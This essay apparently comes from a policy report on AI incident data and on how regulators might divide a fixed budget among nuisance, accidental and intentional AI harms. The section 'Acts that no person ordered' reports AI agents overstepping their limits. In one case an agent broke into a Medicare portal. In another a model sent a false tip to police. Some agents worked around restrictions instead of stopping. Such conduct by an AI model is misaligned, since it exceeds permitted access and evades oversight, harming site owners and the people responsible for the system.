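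Severity is even harder to code. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that rates each incident separately for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. When two experts rated the same ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Mylius also warns that the levels are not equivalent across kinds of harm. An enforcer choosing between cases therefore can't use the scores to compare a serious loss of privacy with a serious physical injury.

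### Why the counts mislead

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a count of incidents depends on three things: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm gets reported. Suppose people use chatbots twice as much as last year, each conversation is as risky as before, and journalists report half as large a share of the harm. Then the number of people harmed doubles, but the count stays the same.

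The share of harms that gets reported changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, notes that reports rise when AI attracts more public attention, and that journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. One editor's curiosity can also affect which cases are recorded. After reading about fake election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for older cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

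Repeated stories inflate the totals. On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and the OECD's software recorded this as two separate hazards. It also recorded a warning by Anthropic's chief executive in a television interview as a hazard. The total also varies between copies of the OECD page. Another copy, with entries two days newer, showed about 17,048, nearly 600 fewer. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) removed entries without real harm from the OECD's list and merged duplicates across three databases, leaving 9,001 incidents since 2016.

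A single entry can also represent thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Three of the 12 summarised many cases, and one of those drew on a figure OpenAI had published about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because of that figure.

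Other misuse stays secret. A scammer who succeeds with a cloned voice has no reason to tell anyone, and the victim may never learn that the voice was artificial. Companies see far more of what happens on their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they have little incentive to share it. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings with the US stock market regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33. Companies reported risks more readily when the harm could cost them money. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and crashes, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.

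Nuisances are the hardest harms to see, because none of these schemes has a category for small losses spread over many people. The nearest is CSET's old severity level "negligible", which covered 46 of its roughly 100 incidents, but that level describes how bad an event was overall, not how widely its harm was spread. In July 2026 Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. The AI Incident Database recorded this as one entry, probably only because so many people lost their accounts at once. Harm that builds slowly is also hard to see. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that someone can report.

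### How often a report leads to action

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked for responses in 9,705 news articles, each linked to an entry in one of the three databases. A language model found no response in 2,803 of them, including some that did not describe an AI incident. Of the 6,893 that the researchers could classify, between 33.5% and 44.6% mentioned legal or regulatory action, depending on the database. That is roughly a quarter to a third of all the entries.

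This is an estimate of how often the press mentions legal action, which is a generous measure of enforcement because it includes private lawsuits and investigations that may not lead to a penalty. Journalists are also more likely to write about a fine than about an engineer's quiet repair. But the researchers usually took the first article about an event, so they would miss a penalty imposed two years later. The results also don't separate intentional harm from accidents, and individual cases are more informative about that difference.

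### Cloned voices and fake reviews

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had arranged the calls, and a magician had made the recording for $150. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller's number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges in June 2025.

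Judged by size, the calls were a nuisance that took less than a minute of each voter's time, though the lie was deliberate and its subject was serious. The commission didn't need to prove that anyone had lost money or missed the vote, because faking a phone number with intent to deceive was already illegal. The case also had a famous victim and an election that made it national news, and few robocalls have either. Fines don't always get paid. *The Wall Street Journal* found in 2019 that the commission had collected $6,790 of the $208.4 million in penalties it had imposed on robocallers since 2015.

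Messages sent in bulk are another nuisance. One takes an official only a few seconds to read, but thousands can bury the genuine complaints that enforcers rely on. Atherton's list includes an AI tool, reportedly backed by the tobacco company Philip Morris, that wrote responses opposing stricter EU tobacco rules. Hoffmann describes internet trolls who reported minority creators' videos to TikTok so often that its software removed them.

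The FTC, the consumer protection agency, did pursue one such tool. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of letting subscribers generate endless detailed product reviews that were not based on experience, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, saying that the complaint did not meet the legal standard and that the order burdened AI innovation. Opponents of the case had a point, since a writing tool also has honest uses and the FTC had not shown that particular reviews deceived anybody. But harm is hard to show for almost any nuisance, because each instance, such as a single fake review, does so little damage.

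### Waymo on the freeway

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

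Because the state controls where driverless cars may operate, it could ban them from the roads where the fault had appeared and leave the rest of the service alone. There was a warning seven months before the ban, when Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, according to an AI Incident Database entry dated 11 April 2026. Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of them without a fix.

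Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. That is a reason not to ban the cars altogether, and California didn't, but it doesn't excuse a specific fault that could kill a road worker. The figure also shows how little a list of incidents can reveal about risk. At least six of Atherton's 148 new entries involve Waymo, but the list doesn't count the trips that ended safely.

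Other authorities have treated robotaxis similarly. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's service after one of its cars struck two pedestrians in December 2025. In the United States, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. An accident on a public road has witnesses, and the operator usually needs permission to keep operating. Most software that screens job applicants or answers customers needs no permit, so officials have no permit to suspend, and the people it treats wrongly may never find out.

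### Grok, sexual deepfakes and fraud

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok by 11 January and restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general opened one into Grok's developer, xAI, on 14 January, and the European Commission opened another on 26 January. The data regulators of Britain (the ICO) and Ireland began investigating in February whether the companies had used personal data lawfully.

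Blocking was faster because a government only had to order internet providers to cut off a service, while investigators have to show which duty the company broke. But blocking also cut off users who had done nothing wrong. Ofcom found that its law let it examine images on X but not those made in the separate Grok app. Under the MIT definitions the harm is intentional, since users asked for the pictures, but the authorities mostly pursued the companies. That makes sense because one safeguard at xAI could prevent more harm than thousands of prosecutions. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images without consent follows the same logic.

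Prosecutors have also pursued individuals. Atherton lists cases against a New Jersey man and a Texas man under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law that criminalizes publishing intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. According to the OECD's monitor, in September 2026 New York authorities seized 12 websites with deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people. An Egyptian court reportedly convicted a man who had used AI-made sexual content to blackmail a relative.

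Fraud looks harder to punish, although scams and impersonation were the largest group in Atherton's latest batch (27 of 148 entries). One entry concerns an Ontario pensioner who lost nearly $1 million to a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister. Another describes a software platform for scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds, and a third describes a trafficked worker forced to run scams in Myanmar. The owner of such a network is much harder to find than a blackmailer who is a relative. Allmendinger and colleagues add that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so a site that shows a scam advertisement loses far less money than the victim does.

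### Acts that no person ordered

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher AI rules.

In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Police systems or staff marked it as spam, so it apparently misled no detective. According to Fortune, the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on other real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The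 company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. By then, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving.

The coding schemes don't clearly classify such acts. Under CSET's old rules, the Medicare break-in would be an accident because the system behaved in a way its operators didn't expect. MIT's scheme treats harm as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the classification depends on whose goal the coder considers. OpenAI's staff presumably didn't want to enter the portal, but the agent may have deliberately got past its login as a step in a task. Hoffmann's "AI failure" is a poor fit if the agent did its task well, and a failure of human oversight may fit better if somebody should have been watching.

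The most practical choice for an enforcer is to treat these acts as accidental, as Brundage and colleagues do, and ask whether the company took reasonable care. But they deserve higher priority than a misdirected email, because an agent that works around restrictions may do so again elsewhere, and a more capable one could do much more damage.

Late reporting is easier to judge than intent. The Australian and American authorities could establish when the company learned of the event and when it told them, without determining what the agent was "trying" to do. But many laws give officials little to enforce on reporting. Under Illinois's definition, for example, a break-in that injures nobody is usually not a reportable incident. The European Commission came closer to enforcement when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their agents' break-ins, but it had gone no further by early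 December.

### What regulators say they put first

Ofcom's enforcement guidelines tell officials to weigh the risk or seriousness of the harm, the strategic value of acting, and the resources needed. Ofcom called the Grok case a matter of the highest priority, which fits the first two criteria but perhaps not the third. It has also used simpler rules against similar services. In November 2025 it fined the operator of a "nudify" website £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, a failure that is easier to prove than harm to the people in the pictures.

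Under its regulatory action policy, the ICO reserves its strongest powers mainly for organisations suspected of repeated or wilful misconduct, or of serious failures to protect personal data. Its 2025 AI strategy, however, focuses on areas where deliberate wrongdoing is not the main worry: how developers use personal data to train large models, automated decisions in hiring and public services, and facial recognition by the police. That year, the ICO also proposed to investigate fewer low-harm complaints and to look for patterns in those it doesn't investigate. If its staff do this, they might notice a nuisance that affects 10,000 people sooner than they would by handling each complaint separately.

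The FTC's cases show its priorities more clearly than a list of criteria does. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases together, including the one against Rytr. Most of the others accused businesses of making false promises about AI, such as easy income from online shops. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation, and five months later the agency set aside the Rytr order. Meanwhile, it sent out its questions about companion chatbots, so the policy change seems to have reduced its interest in fake reviews more than its interest in children's safety.

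All three authorities care about serious harm and vulnerable people, and none of their policies sets aside a share of effort for nuisances, accidents or intentional harm. British officials at least have to explain their choices in terms of published criteria, though the criteria are broad enough to justify most of them.

### The record by kind of harm

| Kind of harm | How often it is reported | Enforcement in the cases above |
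|---|---|---|
| **Nuisance** | Unknown, because no database codes it | A $6 million fine for cloned-voice calls; an order against a fake-review tool, which the FTC later cancelled |
| **Accidental** | 57% of 988 coded incidents were unintentional; 89 of 200 in Hoffmann's sample involved AI failures | California's freeway ban on Waymo; a suspended robotaxi service in China; recalls |
| **Intentional** | 42% of the same 988 incidents, with a share that rose every year from 2021 to 2025 | Investigations and temporary blocks of Grok; 12 seized websites; prosecutions of individuals |
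| **Acts that no person ordered** | No separate count; OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by mid-October 2026 | Formal EU questions; plans for tougher rules in Australia |

Judging by the table, intentional and unintentional harms are both common enough that an enforcer can't safely ignore either, and deliberate misuse makes up a growing share of what the press reports. Authorities that control a permit can act on an accident before anyone is hurt. Existing laws cover some nuisances, although the penalties may not last or may never be paid.

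This evidence can't show that accidents are more frequent than intentional harms, because scammers hide their activity, which makes scams less likely than crashes to be reported. It also can't show which kind enforcers neglect, because the cases are prominent ones chosen to illustrate each kind. A fair comparison needs the share of all incidents of each kind that led to action. Researchers could get closer with existing data. Popchanovska and colleagues coded the responses to about 1,100 entries in the AI Incident Database, and MIT's tracker codes entries in the same database by intent. Matching the two would show whether reported legal action more often follows intentional harm or accidents, at least among the harms that made the news.

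## How should a fixed budget be divided among nuisance, accidental and intentional harms?

No published work seems to rank nuisance, accidental and intentional AI harms for an authority that can't pursue them all. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI harms by subject into six groups, such as bias, privacy and security threats, but does not rank them. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) covers only intentional misuse, which excludes accidents by definition. An enforcer who wants a ranking has to build one from the general theory of law enforcement, which economists developed for offences such as burglary, pollution and tax evasion.

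### How much harm should an enforcer tolerate?

In the essay *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. Becker's answer was to choose the policy that minimises the sum of the net damage from offences, the expense of catching and convicting people, and the burden of the punishments. Even that policy leaves some offenders free, because catching the last few would cost more than it saved.

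*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the research that followed. In its basic model, someone weighs a gain against an expected fine. Suppose a company can save $300,000 by skipping safety tests, doing $1 million of harm, and inspectors catch one such company in four. A fine of $1 million is too small because the company expects to pay only $250,000, less than it saves. The right fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, here $4 million, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm.

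Raising fines is also cheaper than hiring inspectors. With a fine of $8 million, inspectors would need to catch only one company in eight to create an expected penalty of $1 million. But companies can't pay more than they own, and many laws set a lower limit, such as $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Once the fine reaches its limit, only more detection can raise the expected penalty.

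Polinsky and Shavell show that the state should keep adding investigators until (*h* − *pf*) × *n* = 1, where *h* is the harm from one offence, *p* the chance of detection, *f* the fine and *n* the number of offences that the next dollar of enforcement prevents. An offender who is only just deterred would have gained *pf* from the offence, so preventing it benefits society by *h* − *pf* rather than *h*. If the expected fine already equalled the harm, deterring one more offender would bring no net benefit and would still cost money. Some underdeterrence is therefore best, even for an authority with an unlimited budget.

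Some scholars would not count offenders' illicit gains as benefits, and Polinsky and Shavell note that leaving them out would justify more deterrence. For AI, it seems reasonable to count the benefits of a lawful product that sometimes fails but ignore a thief's profits. Australia's Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) recommends measuring the risk of harm against what would realistically happen otherwise. If an enforcer removes a driverless car that crashes less often than the human drivers who replace it, injuries will rise.

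### The next week of work

In Becker's model, society can choose how much to spend on enforcement, but an AI regulator usually has to accept the budget it gets. It will probably run out of money while each extra dollar could still prevent many dollars of harm. It gets the most from its staff by assigning each additional week of work to the kind of case where that work would prevent the most expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability).

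Suppose another week on accidents would prevent $300,000 of harm and another week on fraud would prevent $100,000. The authority should move time from fraud to accidents until an extra week on either would prevent about the same amount. The gap will usually narrow because investigators take the best accident cases first, so each further week on accidents prevents less harm. The authority can therefore have no reason to add staff even for the kind of harm that is largest in total, if the easy work on it is done.

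The estimate should include deterrence. When an authority publicly punishes one company for an unsafe agent, other companies may fix theirs. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, and that a well-publicised case may therefore matter beyond its effect on the defendant. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly held a similar view of certainty and severity. If they are right, rare but huge fines are a poor substitute for investigators, and an authority should be reluctant to let its chance of catching any kind of offender fall close to zero.

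Mistakes also weaken deterrence. If an authority acquits 20% of guilty companies and punishes 10% of innocent ones, the extra penalty a company expects for breaking the rules falls by 30%. Punishing innocent companies weakens deterrence because a company that may pay a fine either way has less reason to obey. An authority that rushes to handle more cases can therefore deter less.

The same work can also detect several kinds of harm. A police officer watching a road may catch both speeding and littering, which Polinsky and Shavell call general enforcement. Likewise, an inspector who spends a week reading a developer's logs may find an agent that deletes files by mistake and a customer who uses the same agent for fraud. The authority should count both discoveries when it assesses the value of that week, and it may not need to divide the week between the two kinds of harm.

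### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An authority has three possible cases. In the nuisance case, a shop's chatbot overcharges a million customers by about $2 each. The accident case is a programme to check AI agents that might delete business records. The fraud case is against a gang that clones voices to rob pensioners.

| Case | Weeks of work | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per week |
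|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuisance** | 10 | $2 million | $200,000 |
| **Accident programme** | 40 | $4 million | $100,000 |
| **Fraud, ordinary losses only** | 50 | $3 million | $60,000 |
| **Fraud, including a possible disaster** | 50 | $8 million | $160,000 |

With 50 weeks of staff time, the authority can either take on both the nuisance case and the accident programme, which together prevent $6 million of harm, or pursue the fraud case, which prevents $3 million. On these figures, it should leave the fraud gang to somebody else, even though the fraud is the only one of the three harms that is intentional.

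Now suppose the gang's software has a one in 1,000 chance of shutting down a national payment system and causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. If the investigation would halve that chance, it would prevent another $5 million of expected harm. That brings the total for the fraud case to $8 million, more than the other two cases combined.

More than half of the fraud case's value comes from the chance of preventing a disaster that will almost certainly never happen. In 999 years out of 1,000, someone reviewing the authority's results would see $3 million of prevented fraud and $6 million of neglected harm, and might call the choice a mistake. An authority that judges its staff only by visible results will discourage them from taking cases like this.

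The example also shows why the manager has to compare whole combinations of cases instead of ranking them by return per week. The nuisance case has the best return, so a manager following that ranking would start with it. That would leave 40 weeks, which is too few for the fraud case, so the manager would move on to the accident programme and prevent $6 million of harm instead of $8 million. Doing half of the fraud investigation may achieve nothing if the prosecutor never gets enough evidence to charge anyone.

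With 60 weeks, the best combination is the nuisance and fraud cases, which together prevent $10 million in harm. The extra ten weeks make room for the nuisance case, but the accident programme still doesn't fit. All-or-nothing choices like these matter less at a large authority, where 100 investigators provide about 5,000 weeks of work a year. A small office can reduce their effect by keeping a few short cases in reserve to fill the gaps between long ones.

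The answer also depends on the yearly chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. With 50 weeks, the fraud case is the best choice only if that chance is above six in 10,000. At one in 2,000, its total value is $5.5 million, less than either of the other two. Ten years without a disaster would do little to narrow the estimate, because such a run is 99.0% likely if the yearly chance is one in 1,000 and 99.5% likely if it is one in 2,000. The answer depends just as much on the assumption that the investigation halves the chance. If it cuts the chance by only 30%, the fraud case ties with the other two.

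Better information can be worth buying before the authority commits its staff. Suppose half the experts think the gang's software can't touch the payment system, and the other half put the chance of disaster at one in 500. The average is still one in 1,000, so the fraud case still looks best at $8 million. But if the authority could find out who was right, it would choose the nuisance and accident work if the first group was right, preventing $6 million, and the fraud case if the second was, preventing $13 million. That averages $9.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than the fraud case alone. A reliable test of the software would therefore be worth up to $1.5 million, provided it didn't use up the investigators' time.

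Deterrence could change the result again. If publicity about the nuisance case led other shops to correct their chatbots, doubling the case's value to $4 million, the nuisance and accident work would together be worth $8 million, the same as the fraud case. Officials can easily abuse this adjustment, since they can claim that almost any case will deter others. They should write down which companies they expect to change and check a few of them afterwards.

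### Should intentional harm come first?

Many people would put fraudsters ahead of careless companies, and one good reason is that fraudsters adapt. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British police detective, treats harms with "conscious opponents" as a special class of problem in *The Character of Harms* (2008). Unlike a chatbot that misquotes prices, a gang may study the regulator, and it will try another trick when banks learn to spot the first. It can also expand quickly once it finds something that works. According to Anderljung and Hazell, 750 words from an OpenAI model cost $0.002 even in 2023, so writing was no longer a gang's main expense in sending more scam messages.

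Adaptation can make a fraud case worth more or less than it first appears. If the gang would triple its takings next year, stopping it now prevents more than this year's losses. But if rivals defraud the same victims instead, stopping the gang prevents less. In the worked example, if rivals replace half of the ordinary fraud, the case prevents $6.5 million of harm and still narrowly wins. If they also obtain the dangerous software, so that half of the whole benefit disappears, it prevents $4 million and loses.

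Sparrow's point is therefore a reason to change how investigators work on fraud, but only sometimes a reason to do more of that work. Investigators need intelligence about what the gang will try next, and they should vary their methods so that the gang can't plan around them. They also can't judge their success by the amount of reported fraud, because a fall in reports may mean that the gang has become better at hiding.

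Blame is another argument for putting intentional harms first. Most people think a thief deserves a harsher punishment than a careless engineer, and Polinsky and Shavell allow for this by counting people's satisfaction at seeing fair punishment as part of social welfare. An authority that let known fraudsters go free while it corrected delivery fees might also lose the public's trust, and with it the complaints and tips it relies on.

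But blame is a better guide to how severely to punish someone than to how many investigators to assign. A pensioner who loses $50,000 because a bank's AI agent sent it to the wrong account is as poor as one who loses it to a thief. If a week of work would save either three pensioners from faulty agents or one from a thief, pursuing the thief first means two more people lose their savings.

Deterrence is also useful against people who mean no harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of bursting and causing $10 million of damage. The company doesn't want a spill, but it chose the cheap tank, and it will choose a better one if it expects to pay for the risk. AI companies make similar choices about how carefully to isolate an agent during a test. They may respond to penalties more reliably than a gang does, because they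 have a known address, assets, and lawyers who keep track of what the regulator announces.

Intent should therefore affect estimates of how fast a harm will grow and whether an investigation will stop it. It is also a reasonable tiebreaker between two cases of similar value, but a poor reason not to fund a much more productive accident programme.

### Should the most severe harms come first?

Someone who cares about severity might reply that a patient's death is equally bad whether a terrorist or a software fault caused it. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that lawmakers systematically neglect rare disasters. Conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Competition makes this worse, because an AI company that spends heavily on preventing a disaster may fall behind rivals that don't, and it would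 bear only part of the damage if the disaster happened.

The theory of fines supports this concern. If a company with $1 billion causes a $10 billion disaster, no court can make it pay more than a tenth of the damage. Relative to the harm, its incentive to be careful is therefore weakest for the largest disasters. An authority can strengthen that incentive by punishing the dangerous act before anything goes wrong. In the chemical example, a company that can't pay $10 million after a spill may be able to pay $1 million, the expected damage, for using the bad tank. For AI, a regulator could fine a developer for testing an agent without proper isolation, even if the agent never escaped.

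Some harms also leave no time for a response. Curl and Rozenshtein give the examples of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and a deepfake that spreads in the last days of an election campaign. A court can't undo an election by awarding damages two years later. Prevention deserves more weight for harms like these than for a billing error, which the company can refund.

Officials can claim that almost any project would prevent a disaster. An official who wants more staff for fraud could raise the estimated chance of a payment system collapse from one in 1,000 to one in 100, which would increase the value of the fraud case from $8 million to $53 million. Nobody could prove the official wrong. If every team did this, the budget would go to the team that described the most frightening disaster.

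As a partial remedy, Sparrow suggests working on the earlier events that could lead to a disaster. An authority can count stolen passwords, agents that get past their restrictions, and monitors that miss them, even though it can't count collapsed payment systems. A team that asks for 50 weeks to prevent a disaster should have to name the steps that lead to it and say which one its work would block. If the team can't, its estimate should count for little, however large the possible damage.

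Kolt would also have regulators give worst-case outcomes extra weight in cost-benefit analysis. If an authority counted each dollar of disaster damage twice, the fraud case in the example would be worth $13 million. This goes further than the expected-harm rule, which treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million. The extra weight makes sense for losses a society might never recover from, but it is harder to justify for damage that a rich country could repair. The authority should at least show its results with and without the extra weight.

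Putting severity first doesn't favour any one of the three kinds of harm, because a disaster can begin with a criminal or with an agent that nobody was watching. Instead, it corrects the estimates of harm. This correction is needed because an authority that counts only the harms it has already seen will give no weight to disasters that haven't happened yet.

### Should the most widespread harms come first?

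Nuisances can do more damage than anyone notices. If ten million people each lose 30 seconds to an automated call, the total is about 83,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is nearly $1.7 million, or about 17 cents per person. As Curl and Rozenshtein point out, a system that relies on lawsuits can systematically fail groups whose members each lose so little, so a public enforcer may be the only body with a reason to act.

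Nuisance cases can also take little work. The overcharging chatbot in the example takes ten weeks because one company runs it and can correct it for all its customers at once. The case is worth pursuing as much because it takes so little work as because of the number of victims. A flood of spam from thousands of unknown senders would be a much worse use of ten weeks, even if it annoyed more people.

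One objection to adding up money is that it treats unlike losses as the same. Twenty-five thousand people who each lose $2 will hardly notice, while one pensioner who loses $50,000 may have to sell a home. The totals are equal, but most people would rather prevent the pensioner's loss. An authority can allow for this by giving each dollar more weight when the loss is large and the victim is poor. It should choose the weights before it sees which cases they favour.

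Another objection is that people and companies deal with many nuisances themselves. Polinsky and Shavell observe that guilt and disapproval control minor misbehaviour, such as pushing into a cinema queue, reasonably well without police. Online platforms can go further and ban a nuisance. Kolt recounts that Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they often looked reliable but were wrong, and there were too many to check one by one. The forum had a strong reason to act because bad answers would drive users away.

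Enforcers should therefore look for nuisances that somebody profits from and nobody else has a reason to stop. A shop that keeps the extra $2 from each customer fits this description, and a telephone company that earns money by carrying automated calls might too. A chatbot that annoys its paying customers usually doesn't, because they can leave.

### Should each kind get a guaranteed minimum?

An authority could reserve, say, 15% of its staff time for each kind of harm and allocate the remaining 55% by expected value. This would protect it against its own errors. For example, if it has badly underestimated nuisances, the few people working on them may notice. Kolt similarly recommends using several regulatory methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

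A minimum share of the budget also preserves deterrence. If companies learn that an authority never investigates losses under $100, some will take $99. Investigating a few of these cases unpredictably each year would give those companies a reason to fear being caught. A minimum also keeps staff in practice. Fraud investigators who spend three years on chatbot pricing will lose touch with informants and with the gangs' methods, and the authority can't rebuild that knowledge in a month.

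The objection is that guarantees can reduce the total harm prevented. In the 60-week example, the best plan is to pursue the nuisance and fraud cases, which would prevent $10 million in harm. A promise to run the accident programme every year would force the authority to drop the fraud case, and the total would fall to $6 million. Even a promise of three weeks for accidents would leave too little time to pursue the nuisance case alongside the fraud case, which would reduce the total by up to $2 million. Guarantees also tend to remain after the reasons for them have gone, because each protected team will defend its share.

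The authority can keep most of the benefits of a fixed division at a lower cost if it reserves staff for detecting each kind of harm but not for full cases. One or two people for each kind could read complaints, check a small random sample and keep up their contacts. They would bring their best cases to a common meeting, which would choose the ones that get the remaining staff. The authority could also set its minimum for each kind of harm over three years instead of one, so that a single large investigation didn't break the rule. This seems better than a fixed division of cases, although no study has tested either approach for AI.

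### When to persuade and when to punish

An authority can handle more cases in the weeks it has if it doesn't prosecute every one. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known method in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, officials persuade and advise. If a company doesn't respond, they move up to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal charges, and at the top they suspend or revoke its licence. If the company starts to cooperate, they move back down.

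Sending warning letters before investigating can save a lot of time. Suppose 100 companies use an agent with the same dangerous fault, a letter takes half a week to prepare and follow up, and a full investigation takes ten weeks. Investigating all 100 would take 1,000 weeks. If the authority writes to all of them and 80 fix the fault, it needs 50 weeks for the letters and 200 to investigate the other 20. It could use the 750 weeks saved to pursue 15 fraud cases of the size in the worked example.

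Persuasion works better when companies believe that harsher penalties will follow if they don't comply. South Korea's science ministry has little to threaten them with, since its maximum fine is about $20,000. The authority also has to deal with the same company often enough to learn how it responds. The approach therefore suits a handful of frontier developers better than thousands of small firms that an inspector may never visit twice.

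The method suits accidents best, because most companies want to avoid them and many will fix a fault once they know about it. It can work for nuisances when a known company causes them. But a fraud gang would treat a friendly letter as a warning to delete its records and change its name. Baldwin and Black, whose *Really Responsive Regulation* builds on the pyramid, also caution against climbing it step by step when the risk is catastrophic. If an agent is about to gain control of a power station, the regulator should order the developer to shut the agent down and discuss cooperation later.

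Polinsky and Shavell add a reason to keep the heaviest penalties for the worst conduct. If a kidnapper faces the same sentence whether or not he kills the victim, the law gives him no reason to spare the victim. Economists call the extra discouragement of worse acts marginal deterrence. A developer that faces the maximum fine for a late report might decide that it has nothing to lose by hiding the incident. Concealment should therefore bring a clearly higher penalty than late reporting, and an authority should put more work into detecting it.

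### Police, courts, insurers and regulators

An AI regulator shouldn't spend time on harm that someone else will prevent just as well. Polinsky and Shavell explain why some law enforcement is private and some public. When victims know who hurt them, they can sue, and they bring their own evidence and lawyers. Otherwise, someone has to find the culprit. Private detectives working for rewards might duplicate one another's efforts and would have little reason to build shared tools such as fingerprint databases. Governments also don't want them to use force.

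Lawsuits work best for large accidents with an identifiable defendant. If an agent deletes a firm's only copy of its records, the firm knows which product did it and may have millions of dollars at stake. The regulator can leave the lawsuit to the firm and concentrate on whether the same fault threatens anyone else. Lawsuits do little about two-dollar losses unless thousands of customers can join one case, and many American contracts require customers to give up that right in the small print.

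Lawsuits also have an advantage over safety rules. A company that meets a rule usually pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to limit its activity. Suppose a developer's agents obey every rule and still cause $1 of damage per thousand sessions. If the developer goes from one million sessions a day to ten million, the daily damage rises from $1,000 to $10,000, but its fines stay at zero. If it had to pay for all the damage regardless of fault, it would take the extra $9,000 a day into account.

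A regulator's priorities should change when the right to sue changes. Under Ball's proposed certification scheme, for example, victims of fraud could no longer bring negligence and similar claims against a certified developer over a customer's misuse, though consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. The regulator would then have to spend more time checking whether the certifiers took misuse seriously.

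Police have to do most of the direct work against criminals because they can search homes, make arrests and ask other countries for help. Prison matters because many offenders couldn't pay a fine large enough to deter them. As Polinsky and Shavell note, it also stops them from offending while they are inside, and losing a licence can have a similar effect. An AI developer can disrupt a gang within minutes by closing its accounts, though the gang may open new ones or switch to a model it can run on its own computers.

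A regulator can still reduce fraud without catching a fraudster. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages: a person obtains the means, uses them and causes harm, and others then respond. A regulator could press developers to check who their customers are, or platforms to remove fake advertisements before many people see them. Such steps can also interfere with legitimate uses, as when a filter that blocks scam letters also blocks honest sales letters. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict what AI systems can do only when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be narrow.

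As a starting point, Curl and Rozenshtein would hold responsible the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. For unpredictable system failures, that may be the developer or the company that deploys the system. For deliberate misuse, they say it may be the user. But the user may be anonymous and abroad, so a regulator with few staff will often do better to ask what the developer could reasonably have done to prevent the misuse, as the authorities mostly did when people used Grok to make sexual images.

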